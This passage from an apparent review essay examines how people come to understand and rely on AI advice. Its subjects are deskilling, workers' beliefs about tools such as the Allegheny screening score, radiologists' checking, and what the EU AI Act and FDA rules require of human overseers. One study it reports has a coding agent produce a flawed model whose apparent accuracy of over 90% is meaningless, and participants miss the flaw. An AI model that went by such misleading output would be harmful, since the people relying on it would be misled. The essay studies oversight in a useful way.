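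Both changes would look like progress, because she began with 70. But after the second change, she has lost her advantage with patients who live alone, so she and the program can no longer reach 86 by dividing the cases. A hospital that tests only her overall accuracy won't notice the loss.

If the AI is better on every kind of case that anyone can identify, a person working alone usually loses nothing by coming to agree with it. They may even gain a lot, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with a more accurate AI often do worse than the AI does alone. But a group can still lose by coming to agree with the AI, as the example of the five doctors shows. Even if the AI were better than each doctor on every kind of patient, their separate judgements would still catch some of its errors.

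A single user can also catch the AI's errors if she can tell when she has good reason to be more confident than usual. A doctor who is right less often than the AI may still know that today's blood sample came from the wrong patient. If the hospital expects her to catch such errors, it should judge her by how many she corrects as well as by her overall accuracy, because someone who thinks exactly like the AI would miss its mistakes however accurate she was.

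### Protecting what users know

When users decide first, the hospital gets an answer that the current recommendation hasn't influenced. It can then combine separate judgements and notice if the user's own accuracy changes. But deciding first doesn't protect what users know over time. In the face experiment, people always answered first and still became more biased, and in the nutrition experiment, people who answered first didn't learn.

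Withholding advice on some cases gives users practice and keeps them from seeing some of the AI's errors. Ma and colleagues improved decisions by hiding the AI's recommendation when the user seemed more likely to be right, though they didn't test how this affected people's skill. In theory, this method should preserve the doctor's judgement about patients who live alone. But it works only if the hospital already knows where she is better than the AI, and it wouldn't protect her from an undiscovered error in the AI.

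A system can also show the explanation without the recommendation, as in the nutrition experiment. This is the best-supported way to help people learn, but Gajos and Mamykina tested it only with an AI that was always right. It also requires more effort from the user, so it suits training better than emergencies. Fügener and colleagues recommend personalising advice, which worked well for individuals and groups in their study.

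Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, either in routine work or in simulation. That may not be enough on its own. The doctors in the Polish study did nearly half of their later examinations without AI, so if their performance really did fall, frequent work without AI didn't prevent it. Practice before using an AI isn't always enough either, since it didn't stop people from following wrong advice in the tissue experiment.

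Practice may work better if doctors find out what they missed. During an ordinary colonoscopy without AI, a doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually gets no sign of it. A hospital could instead have doctors practice on recordings in which specialists have marked every growth, then show them what they missed, with an explanation. People in the nutrition experiment learned well from this kind of feedback, and practicing on recordings wouldn't put patients at risk.

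Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. This is sensible, but ordinary records detect a loss of skill slowly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 examinations from before the AI and 820 from after. The Polish doctors averaged only 76 examinations each without AI across both periods. A hospital could use such records to follow a large department, but regular tests on the marked recordings would be a better way to learn whether one doctor is getting worse.

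## How understanding develops at work over weeks and months

Most experiments on AI advice last less than an hour. They show how people react to an AI they have just started using, but not what those people would believe after months of working with it. Longer studies usually follow fewer people and control fewer of the conditions they work under, so their results are harder to interpret.

### Six weeks with a screen outside the manager's office

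In *How it Works*, Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007) followed eight employees of a university's human resources department for six weeks. Screens outside their managers' offices showed a colour between red (busy) and green (free to talk). A statistical program, trained for three months on the managers' own hourly reports, chose the colour from signs such as talking and typing. It couldn't detect whether the door was open or the manager was in the room. The researchers interviewed the employees once before the screens went up and four times afterwards, about a week apart. They asked what the system sensed and how it chose a colour.

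The employees' beliefs about what the system sensed became more accurate. They listed fewer sensors as the weeks passed but still named about two correct ones, so they had mostly dropped wrong guesses. Their reasons for ruling out sensors weren't always good. One person correctly ruled out cameras because they seemed "too Big Brother". Another wrongly ruled out sound because the screen hadn't changed after she talked in her manager's office.

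Beliefs about how the system worked hardly changed. Two employees thought it followed simple rules, and two thought it recognised activities and ranked them by importance. Three thought it compared current activity with an average, which was closest to the truth. The eighth believed throughout that the manager set the colour by hand. When the screen showed red and the manager was free, this employee assumed she hadn't pressed the key yet.

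For half of the employees, the screen also listed up to three signs that led to the current colour, such as "talking detected". The list made no significant difference, but with about four people in each group, only a very large effect would have been detectable. Employees who learned of a new sensor from the screen had usually forgotten it by the next interview. The person who believed the colour was controlled manually thought the signs were there to justify the manager's choice.

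A belief about a single sensor is easy to test, because anyone can talk and watch the screen. Telling a system of rules from a system of averages is much harder, since the screen would turn red under either one when the manager is on the phone. The employees also had little need to know the difference, as people reported relying on the screen to decide whether to interrupt in only nine of 43 short surveys completed at the doors. The interviews may also have helped keep the employees' theories stable, since someone who has explained a theory three times may be reluctant to offer a new one.

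### Working out a risk score from cases and colleagues

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had stronger reasons to understand their system. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a call screener runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which gives a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will later place the child in foster care. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed 13 of these workers after the county had used the tool for about five years.

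Most of the workers knew very little about how the tool worked. The county had published documentation but deliberately told workers little, so that they wouldn't adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. The workers therefore taught themselves. They bet informally on the score before running the tool. They talked about surprising scores across an open office, although the rules assign each case to one screener and one supervisor. They also ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see how much that person's records mattered.

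Many of the beliefs they formed this way were right, at least about the direction of an effect.

| What workers believed | What the AFST did |
|---|---|
| Many earlier reports about a family raise the score | They raised it |
| Contact with public services raises it | Some criminal and substance-abuse records raised it, but welfare records had not counted since November 2018 |
| More people in the report raise it | More parents, victims and alleged perpetrators raised it, but more children lowered it |
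| Younger victims raise it | Largely true |
| The type of allegation hardly matters (some workers) | It had counted since 2018 |

The mistaken beliefs about welfare records and allegations would have been correct before the 2018 changes. The developers had added allegations to the tool because workers asked for them, yet years later some workers still didn't know it used them. During the study, one screener said that allegations had no effect on the score, then reran an old case with new allegations and saw the score rise.

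Guessing scores teaches people what the AFST will recommend, but not whether the recommendation is right. The workers judged that from what they had heard on the phone. Parents in a custody dispute, for example, may report each other repeatedly, which raises the score without any new danger to the child. In another case, the workers overrode the tool because its score counted the records of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Kawakami and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by De-Arteaga and others that found the workers could reliably detect and override erroneous scores.

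Some disagreements came from different questions rather than errors. The AFST predicts what will happen over two years, while the workers mainly wanted to know whether a child was safe now. A score can be a good forecast of foster care and still be a poor guide to a child's immediate safety.

### How beliefs spread through a team

Talking to colleagues gives each worker more evidence. If nine screeners each see one puzzling score a week and discuss it, each of them learns from nine scores. But a false explanation spreads just as easily. One screener told Kawakami and colleagues that workers "constantly" end up assuming that one factor must be driving a score. Once a whole office shares such an assumption, it can seem well established even if it began as one person's guess. Kawakami and colleagues didn't trace beliefs from one worker to another or test whether talking made them more accurate.

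People who work near each other don't necessarily share what they learn. Tullio and colleagues had expected the office workers to hear one another's theories, but the workers rarely discussed the system. Some worried that doing so would be "cheating", although nobody had discouraged it.

An agency can also make discussion part of the procedure. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, describes team meetings in which workers first hear the whole allegation read aloud. Someone, usually the supervisor, then looks up the risk score, and the team talks until everyone agrees on what to do. This order lets workers form a view of the case before hearing the score. But a unanimous decision hides who had doubts, so the team can't learn from a later outcome whose judgement was better.

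### Who investigates a disagreement with the AI

People can learn from a disagreement with an AI only if they look into it. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports a ten-month study of 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. In each department, the radiologists made their own diagnosis before looking at the AI's result, which came without an explanation. The two differed in most of the cases the researchers saw.

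Radiologists looking for lung cancer routinely investigated the AI's marks by zooming in, scrolling through the surrounding tissue, changing the contrast and checking older scans. One found three marks he hadn't expected, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. In the departments that diagnosed breast cancer and estimated children's bone age, radiologists either ignored the AI or accepted its result without much thought.

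Workload is part of the explanation. The breast radiologists saw more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. If the AI marked two harmless spots per patient and each took 30 seconds to examine, checking them would add 100 minutes to the day. But the lung radiologists were overstretched too, and they thought the extra time was worth it.

The lung radiologists may also have had more to gain. Their hardest task was to find small nodules among hundreds of similar white spots, and a mark on the scan helps with that. They could also check the AI's marks themselves, because a CT scan let them follow a spot through many thin slices to see whether it was a nodule or a blood vessel. Over the years, they had seen the AI catch things they had missed. For the breast radiologists, the harder task was to decide whether a suspicious area was malignant, and a mark without reasons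 didn't help with that.

The breast radiologists had come to the opposite view after years of checking the AI's marks and finding nothing of concern. They may have been right, as the study couldn't establish whose judgements were better and the radiologists rarely learned patients' long-term outcomes. But because they dismissed the AI's results, they had little chance to notice when it was right. In one case, a radiologist recalled a patient because of an area the AI hadn't marked, and a colleague judged it benign a week later. The AI's result had been consistent with that judgement, but no one noticed until someone happened to look back at the old scan.

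Blame affected reliance in both workplaces, but in opposite directions. The radiologists were responsible for the diagnosis whatever the AI showed. One explained that if an area concerned her, she couldn't skip a biopsy just because the AI had classified it as normal. In Allegheny County, workers felt they would have to answer for disagreeing with the AFST. One supervisor said, "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". An analytics team reported at monthly meetings on how often workers overrode the highest scores, and some workers said they sometimes agreed with the AFST against their own judgement.

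Workers who overrode a high score also had to write an explanation. The designers wanted this to make workers reflect, but workers found it tedious, and some may have agreed with a score to avoid it. When they used the form to report a possible error, they often got no reply or an explanation of why the score was right. They told Kawakami and colleagues that they now disagreed with the AFST less than they once had, and discussed it critically with each other less often. A manager who saw only the falling number of overrides might think the workers had come to trust the tool, when some had given up challenging it. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a study of an agency in Wisconsin, also describes staff using algorithms under organisational and legal pressure.

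These studies describe older systems, but some experts think the problem persists. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, quotes the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar calling radiology "stuck between distrust and dependence". This is an opinion from an editorial rather than a measured result.

### Why ratings of a chatbot rise

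Evidence on language models covers more people but less time. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, September 2026) reported on 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The chatbot used summaries of earlier conversations for one group and answers from a survey about the participant's life for another, and had no personal information about the rest.

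In all three groups, people rated the chatbot as more competent and more useful as the days went on. Both ratings rose by an average of 0.14 points per session, or a little over half a point from the first session to the fifth. People also felt closer to it and reported taking more of its advice. Their ratings of how appropriate its responses were didn't change.

The chatbot without personal information kept nothing from one day to the next, so it can't have become more competent by learning about its users. The users may have learned to ask better questions, which would make it more useful to them. Or they may have become more comfortable with it, or come to trust it more, as people do with an adviser who is always polite and never obviously wrong.

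Familiarity or trust seems a more likely explanation than a better understanding of the AI. Users who were learning where it failed should have lowered their opinion of some of its advice and raised their opinion of the rest. They also had little to learn from, because five days is rarely long enough to find out whether advice about a friendship was good. If the responses had improved, users would probably have rated them as more appropriate too. But this is a guess, because none of the reported measures tested understanding.

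The researchers tested overreliance directly by asking participants to decide which of an AI's suggestions for using a household object were possible. The groups accepted similar numbers of impossible suggestions. But participants took this test only after the last session, so it can't show whether five days with the chatbot had made them more or less careful. Adding a test on the first day, and a group that didn't use the chatbot in between, would have helped separate learning from trust.

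### Understanding systems that act

Bad advice from an AI does no harm until someone follows it. An AI agent carries out a series of steps itself, so it may have built several more steps on a mistake before anyone looks. Users therefore need to know when to step in and how to find where an error began, as well as when the final result is likely to be wrong.

For *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Microsoft employees who built and used tools in which several AI agents work together on a task. Many thought of the agents as a team of specialists, such as an engineer and a product manager. One person compared the agents to tradespeople building a house, to the front and back office of a business, and to a personal shopping assistant who deals with many shops. Others thought of the agents as software components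 that each take an input and return a predictable output.

Someone who thinks of the agents as a team may expect the reviewer to catch the writer's mistakes, but interviewees described agents passing errors on to each other and getting stuck in unproductive loops. Someone who thinks of them as software components may expect the same request to produce the same result, which it often doesn't. If five agents work in sequence, each is right 95% of the time and none corrects another's mistakes, the final result will be right only about 77% of the time. A user who has found one agent reliable could easily overlook this.

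These people built such systems, and the researchers interviewed each of them once. The study therefore shows what knowledgeable users believed, but not how they came to believe it or what an ordinary office worker would think.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, October 2026) describes a study in which 20 professionals at a technology company used a coding agent. They had 30 minutes to build a program that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data didn't record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute for that information. Without guidance, the agent built the substitute from the same facts it then used to make the predictions, so the program's apparent accuracy of more than 90% was meaningless.

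Fifteen people produced a working program. Eleven of the programs had this flaw, and none of the people who made them noticed. The eight participants with the most data-science expertise finished less of the task than the other 12, but they averaged 51% on questions about what they had built, compared with 22% for the ten less expert participants who got far enough to be scored. People who had trusted AI more beforehand were more confident in their results (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no better.

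Participants also judged their own involvement poorly. On a five-level scale, the less expert group said they would stay about one level more involved than they did, while the experts' estimates were about right on average. Only four of the 20 participants changed their answer after the session, so most learned little from the task about how much they delegated. The question was about their usual work, but the task was new to them, which may explain some of the gap.

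### Following the same people or comparing different ones

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues compared novices and experts in data science, not new and experienced users of AI. Their measure of expertise also included how often people did data science with AI, and the experts tended to trust AI more. The results therefore can't show what a novice would learn from a year with the agent. Finding that out requires questioning the same people repeatedly, as Tullio and colleagues did.

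Comparing new users with experienced ones is quicker than following the same people over time, but it can make it look as if beliefs changed when they didn't. Suppose 100 people start using an AI. Half think it is right 80% of the time, half think it is right 50% of the time, and nobody changes their mind. If 40 of the sceptics stop using it within a year, the average estimate among the remaining users is 75%. The average among new users is 65%, so experience would seem to have raised confidence by ten points.

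Following the same people reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In the chatbot study, about 10% of those who finished the first session dropped out before the end, at similar rates in all groups. The researchers analysed only people who completed all five sessions, and those who came to dislike the chatbot may have been more likely to leave. Still, dropout can't plausibly explain the whole average rise in rated competence, because everyone who left would have had to lower their rating by about five points to cancel it. Dropout matters more in small studies. Tullio and colleagues lost one of nine employees after two weeks, and that person's beliefs could have changed the overall findings.

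Changes to the AI complicate both designs. If a user's belief changes after an update, researchers can't easily tell whether the user learned something or the AI became different. In a comparison, experienced users may know less about the current version than newcomers do, because they learned on the old one. Tullio and colleagues avoided this by keeping their system fixed. The radiologists' tools also stayed the same during the study, because American regulators don't allow an approved medical AI to keep learning in use. Companies now often replace language models within months, so users' knowledge may go out of date sooner than studies of fixed systems suggest.

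### What has been checked over months

Workplace studies support the finding that false beliefs about an AI can outlast contrary evidence. The office worker kept believing in the hidden button for weeks, and child-welfare workers held beliefs that were years out of date. But neither study measured how fast people should have changed their minds, so neither confirms that people update at half the speed of Bayes' rule.

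There is also evidence from practice that people can learn when to override an AI. The child-welfare workers succeeded mainly because they had information about families that the AFST lacked. Players of the Marvin game, by contrast, had to find a pattern in errors using only what they could see. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes a later project in which workers at the same agency helped design training about the tool, so training was still needed after more than five years of use.

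Asking people for their own answer first reduced overreliance in short experiments, but at the hospital it wasn't enough to make people think about the AI's answer. All the radiologists made their own judgment before seeing the AI's, but only one department regularly investigated disagreements. Allegheny County's override form suggests another difficulty, because it required effort only from people who disagreed with a high score, which made agreeing easier.

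Researchers have also measured doctors' unaided performance over months, with conflicting results in colonoscopy. None of the workplace studies described here tested whether first impressions last, whether people remember lessons about an AI's weak spots, or whether comparing users' results with the AI's improves how they rely on it. A hospital could test all three by asking doctors every month to predict the AI's errors on new cases. Questioning some doctors only at the start and end would show how much the monthly questions themselves taught the others.

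## What the law requires users to understand

Lawmakers often require a person to supervise an AI, hoping the person will notice and reject bad recommendations. The person can do this only if they understand the AI well enough, which experiments show is hard to achieve. The main law in Europe is the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) leaves some medical software unregulated if, among other conditions, clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations.

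### What the EU AI Act asks for

The relevant duties mostly concern "high-risk" systems, which include many AI medical devices and AI that assesses people's creditworthiness. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops or sells the system, and the deployer, which uses it. For the readmission program, the supplier is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances in which it could cause harm and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people.

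The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers to design AI systems so that overseers can understand a system's relevant capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The provider only has to make all this possible, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", so it could comply even if a particular doctor never understood the system.

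*Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, comes closer to requiring actual understanding. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The article doesn't define competence or set a minimum time for each decision, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff.

Awareness of automation bias is also a modest goal. In Vicente and Matute's tissue experiment, most participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, but many followed it anyway.

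### What applies in December 2026

Only one of the four articles on users' understanding applies so far. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the other three without rewording them.

| Article | Who has to act | Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Provider and deployer | Support the AI literacy of their staff | Since February 2025, in its present form since 27 July 2026 |
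| 13 | Provider | Supply instructions for use | Credit: 2 December 2027. Medical devices: 2 August 2028 |
| 14 | Provider | Make effective oversight possible | Same dates |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent overseers and monitor the system | Same dates |

The delay is 16 months for credit systems and a year for medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit systems among those affected.

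The Omnibus also weakened Article 4, which covers AI systems of every risk level. Organisations previously had to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy", according to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*. Now they have to take measures to support its development, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The stated reason is that the old duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened small ones. That is a fair point about a bakery that uses a chatbot to write adverts, but a poor reason to expect less of a hospital. The stricter duties for hospitals are still more than a year away, and until then the AI Act requires the hospital to help the doctor learn about AI, but not to make sure she understands the program.

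Some systems will also be exempt from the later duties. If a supplier first sells the program in July 2028, it can keep selling it after August without complying, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

For medical devices, the content of the duties could also change. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit requirements such as those in Articles 13 and 14 because other product laws already give equal protection. It can't limit Article 26 this way.

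The Commission must also publish guidelines on applying all three postponed articles. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes drafts from around July 2026, but these cover which systems are high-risk and the Act's separate transparency rules. The most detailed official advice on oversight is therefore *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. It is practical advice and explicitly not a legal interpretation.

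### The FDA's test of independent review

Under a 2016 US law, software that gives clinicians recommendations is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies them. The current version is dated 29 January and replaced one issued on 6 January.

Under the law's fourth criterion, as quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy, the software must be intended to let clinicians "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. The other criteria exclude some software, such as AI that analyses colonoscopy images, however well its recommendations are explained.

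Law firms' commentaries describe how the FDA judges whether clinicians can review the software's advice, though at least one, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), discusses the 6 January version of the guidance. According to the National Law Review, the software should describe its inputs and the quality of its data, explain its methods, testing and limitations in plain language, and show relevant facts about the patient. The FDA also considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. Clinicians who have to decide quickly may have no chance to review anything. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency hasn't said which decisions count as time-critical.

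Considering time pressure makes sense, since the breast radiologists in Lebovitz and colleagues' study were very short of time and rarely investigated the AI's results. But non-urgent work can also cause time pressure. For example, a doctor with 12 patients to discharge before noon would need an hour to spend five minutes reviewing each recommendation.

In Europe, high-risk systems must allow for oversight, whereas in the United States, software that clinicians can review may avoid device regulation altogether. The US exemption gives suppliers a good reason to disclose how their software works, but it also means that the FDA doesn't check before sale whether clinicians can use the disclosed information.

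They may not always be able to do so. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Wrong recommendations with limited but easily understood explanations made the clinicians' choices significantly less accurate. A clinician may understand the reason given for a recommendation and still be unable to tell that the recommendation is wrong.

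### What instructions can teach the doctor

Suppose the readmission program is a high-risk medical device and all the European duties apply. The doctor could learn from its instructions that the data have no field for help at home, and that in tests the program was right about only 60% of patients over 90. She might take years to discover either fact by herself. Kulesza and colleagues' radio study suggests that a short explanation can improve people's mental models for at least several days. But under Article 13 the instructions are for the deployer, so the hospital still has to make sure that they reach her.

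The supplier can't tell her how accurate she is, because it has never tested her. It also can't know in advance how well the program will do on this hospital's patients. She and the hospital have to learn both from cases with known outcomes.

Article 26 requires the hospital to monitor the program and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. This could supply some of the evidence, but the duty is mainly meant to catch risks and serious incidents. The article doesn't require the hospital to record what the doctor would have decided alone, or to tell her how her patients fared. (For banks, following financial governance rules counts as fulfilling the monitoring duty.)

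Training can fill part of the gap. The EDPS recommends showing overseers examples of wrong recommendations and how to respond to them, and cites research in which exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias. It also recommends telling them which kind of error is worse. In the readmission program, a missed warning may harm a patient, while a false one may only lead to an unnecessary visit from a nurse. These recommendations are consistent with the experiments on teaching people where an AI fails, although half of Mozannar and colleagues' participants still had the wrong rules after seeing good examples.

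### Who has to act when the program changes

An update can suddenly make the doctor's knowledge of the program wrong. In the earlier example, the new version was more accurate overall but made new errors on elderly patients. If the supplier changed only the accuracy figure in the instructions, they would be correct, but the doctor would still follow the program's advice on those patients.

The supplier should report the errors that the new version introduces, because it is the only party likely to have compared the two versions on thousands of cases. Article 13 covers part of this by requiring the instructions to describe changes the supplier planned at the time of the original assessment and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. But it doesn't explicitly require a list of cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

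The hospital then has to retrain its doctors. Article 26 can be read as requiring this, because a doctor trained on the old version may no longer have the necessary competence, but it doesn't say when training has to be repeated. The hospital's duties are clearer if it has reason to think that normal use of the program has become dangerous. It then has to stop using the program and inform the supplier and the authorities.

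The Omnibus has a stronger rule for the rarer case where the hospital substantially modifies the program itself. The hospital then takes over the provider's duties, and the original supplier has to tell it about "known limitations and failure modes". Doctors would benefit from the same information after every update.

### How an inspector could check understanding

An inspector could easily ask for training certificates, but these show only that the doctor attended. The Omnibus lets inspectors from the EU's AI Office question staff, but only when inspecting systems that the office supervises. These are mainly systems made by the same company or group as the general-purpose AI they are built on. A hospital that buys its program from another company answers to national authorities instead.

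Interviews would identify a doctor who knows nothing about the program, but they are worse at identifying one who can recite its limitations yet doesn't act on them.

How often overseers follow an AI is also hard to interpret. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendation 95% of the time. As the EDPS says, this raises the question of whether the officers were judging for themselves, but the rate alone isn't enough to answer it. Suppose an AI is right on 95 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and two overseers each follow it in 95 of them. One rejects only the five wrong recommendations and gets all 100 cases right. The other rejects five right recommendations, accepts the five wrong ones and gets 90 cases right.

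A prediction test would give the inspector more information. The hospital could pick 40 past patients, 20 whose cases the program got right and 20 whose cases it got wrong, and ask the doctor which were which. Someone guessing would get 26 or more right only about 4% of the time. The cases would have to be new to her, and the hospital would need a fresh set after each update to the program.

The EDPS describes threat image projection, which airports use to test security screeners during normal work. Fictional weapons are added to X-ray images at unpredictable moments, and screeners find out immediately whether they missed one. A hospital could test doctors in a similar way by planting false AI recommendations in practice sessions, though it shouldn't do so with real patients. The sessions should also include plenty of correct recommendations, or doctors will learn to pass by rejecting everything.

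The AI Act doesn't prescribe any of these tests. The EDPS sees an urgent need for standard ways to measure how well oversight works, which suggests that inspectors don't yet have an agreed method.

### Whether oversight rules protect flawed systems

Ben Green argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that such rules can do harm. He says people can't reliably provide the oversight the rules assume, but a human's presence makes a flawed system seem acceptable. Authorities then adopt systems they should have rejected, and the overseer may get the blame when something goes wrong.

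Suppose, for example, that a program is wrong about 20 of 100 patients, and a hospital approves it because doctors will check every recommendation. The doctors correct five of the 20 errors but also reverse four of the 80 right answers. The final decisions are wrong about 19 patients, only one fewer than with the program alone. If the hospital would have rejected the program for making 20 errors, the doctors' checks should not change that decision.

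Several cases in the EDPS report support Green. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme sent people demands to repay welfare benefits. Staff were formally responsible for checking the demands, but many approved them without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume. In Poland, advisers at job centres could override a program that sorted unemployed people into categories, but some managers discouraged or forbade this, and advisers had too much work and too little training. The EDPS also cites a study of 1,400 hiring and lending professionals by the Commission's research centre. Participants were no more inclined to follow an AI designed to be fair than one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

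One reply is that these failures had causes that organisations can fix. The EDPS cites Sarah Sterz and colleagues, who argue that effective oversight needs a way to intervene, the right information, real authority to override, and intentions that fit the role. The Polish advisers often lacked that authority, and the Robodebt staff worked under targets that undermined their intentions, so neither case shows what well-supported overseers could do. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County did catch some of their tool's errors, because they had information about families that the tool lacked.

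Johann Laux proposes starting from the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. His proposals, which the EDPS also sets out, include rotating overseers, having several people decide together, and publishing test results on how well oversight works. The AI Act requires a second person in only one case, remote biometric identification, where two people normally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

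These replies are convincing where overseers have time and can draw on knowledge that the AI lacks. They are much weaker where the AI's errors follow no pattern that a person could recognise. Better training also can't make a system acceptable if its purpose is objectionable. The EDPS accepts this part of Green's argument and says that authorities should reject some systems outright, such as emotion recognition in recruitment.

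Green and Laux also agree, despite their different conclusions, that organisations should justify a system before using it. For the readmission program, the hospital could ask trained doctors to judge past patients with the program's advice, under normal time pressure, and compare their decisions with the program's own. If the doctors corrected more errors than they introduced, the hospital could count on their oversight when deciding whether to adopt the program. Otherwise, it would have to judge the program as if nobody were checking it.
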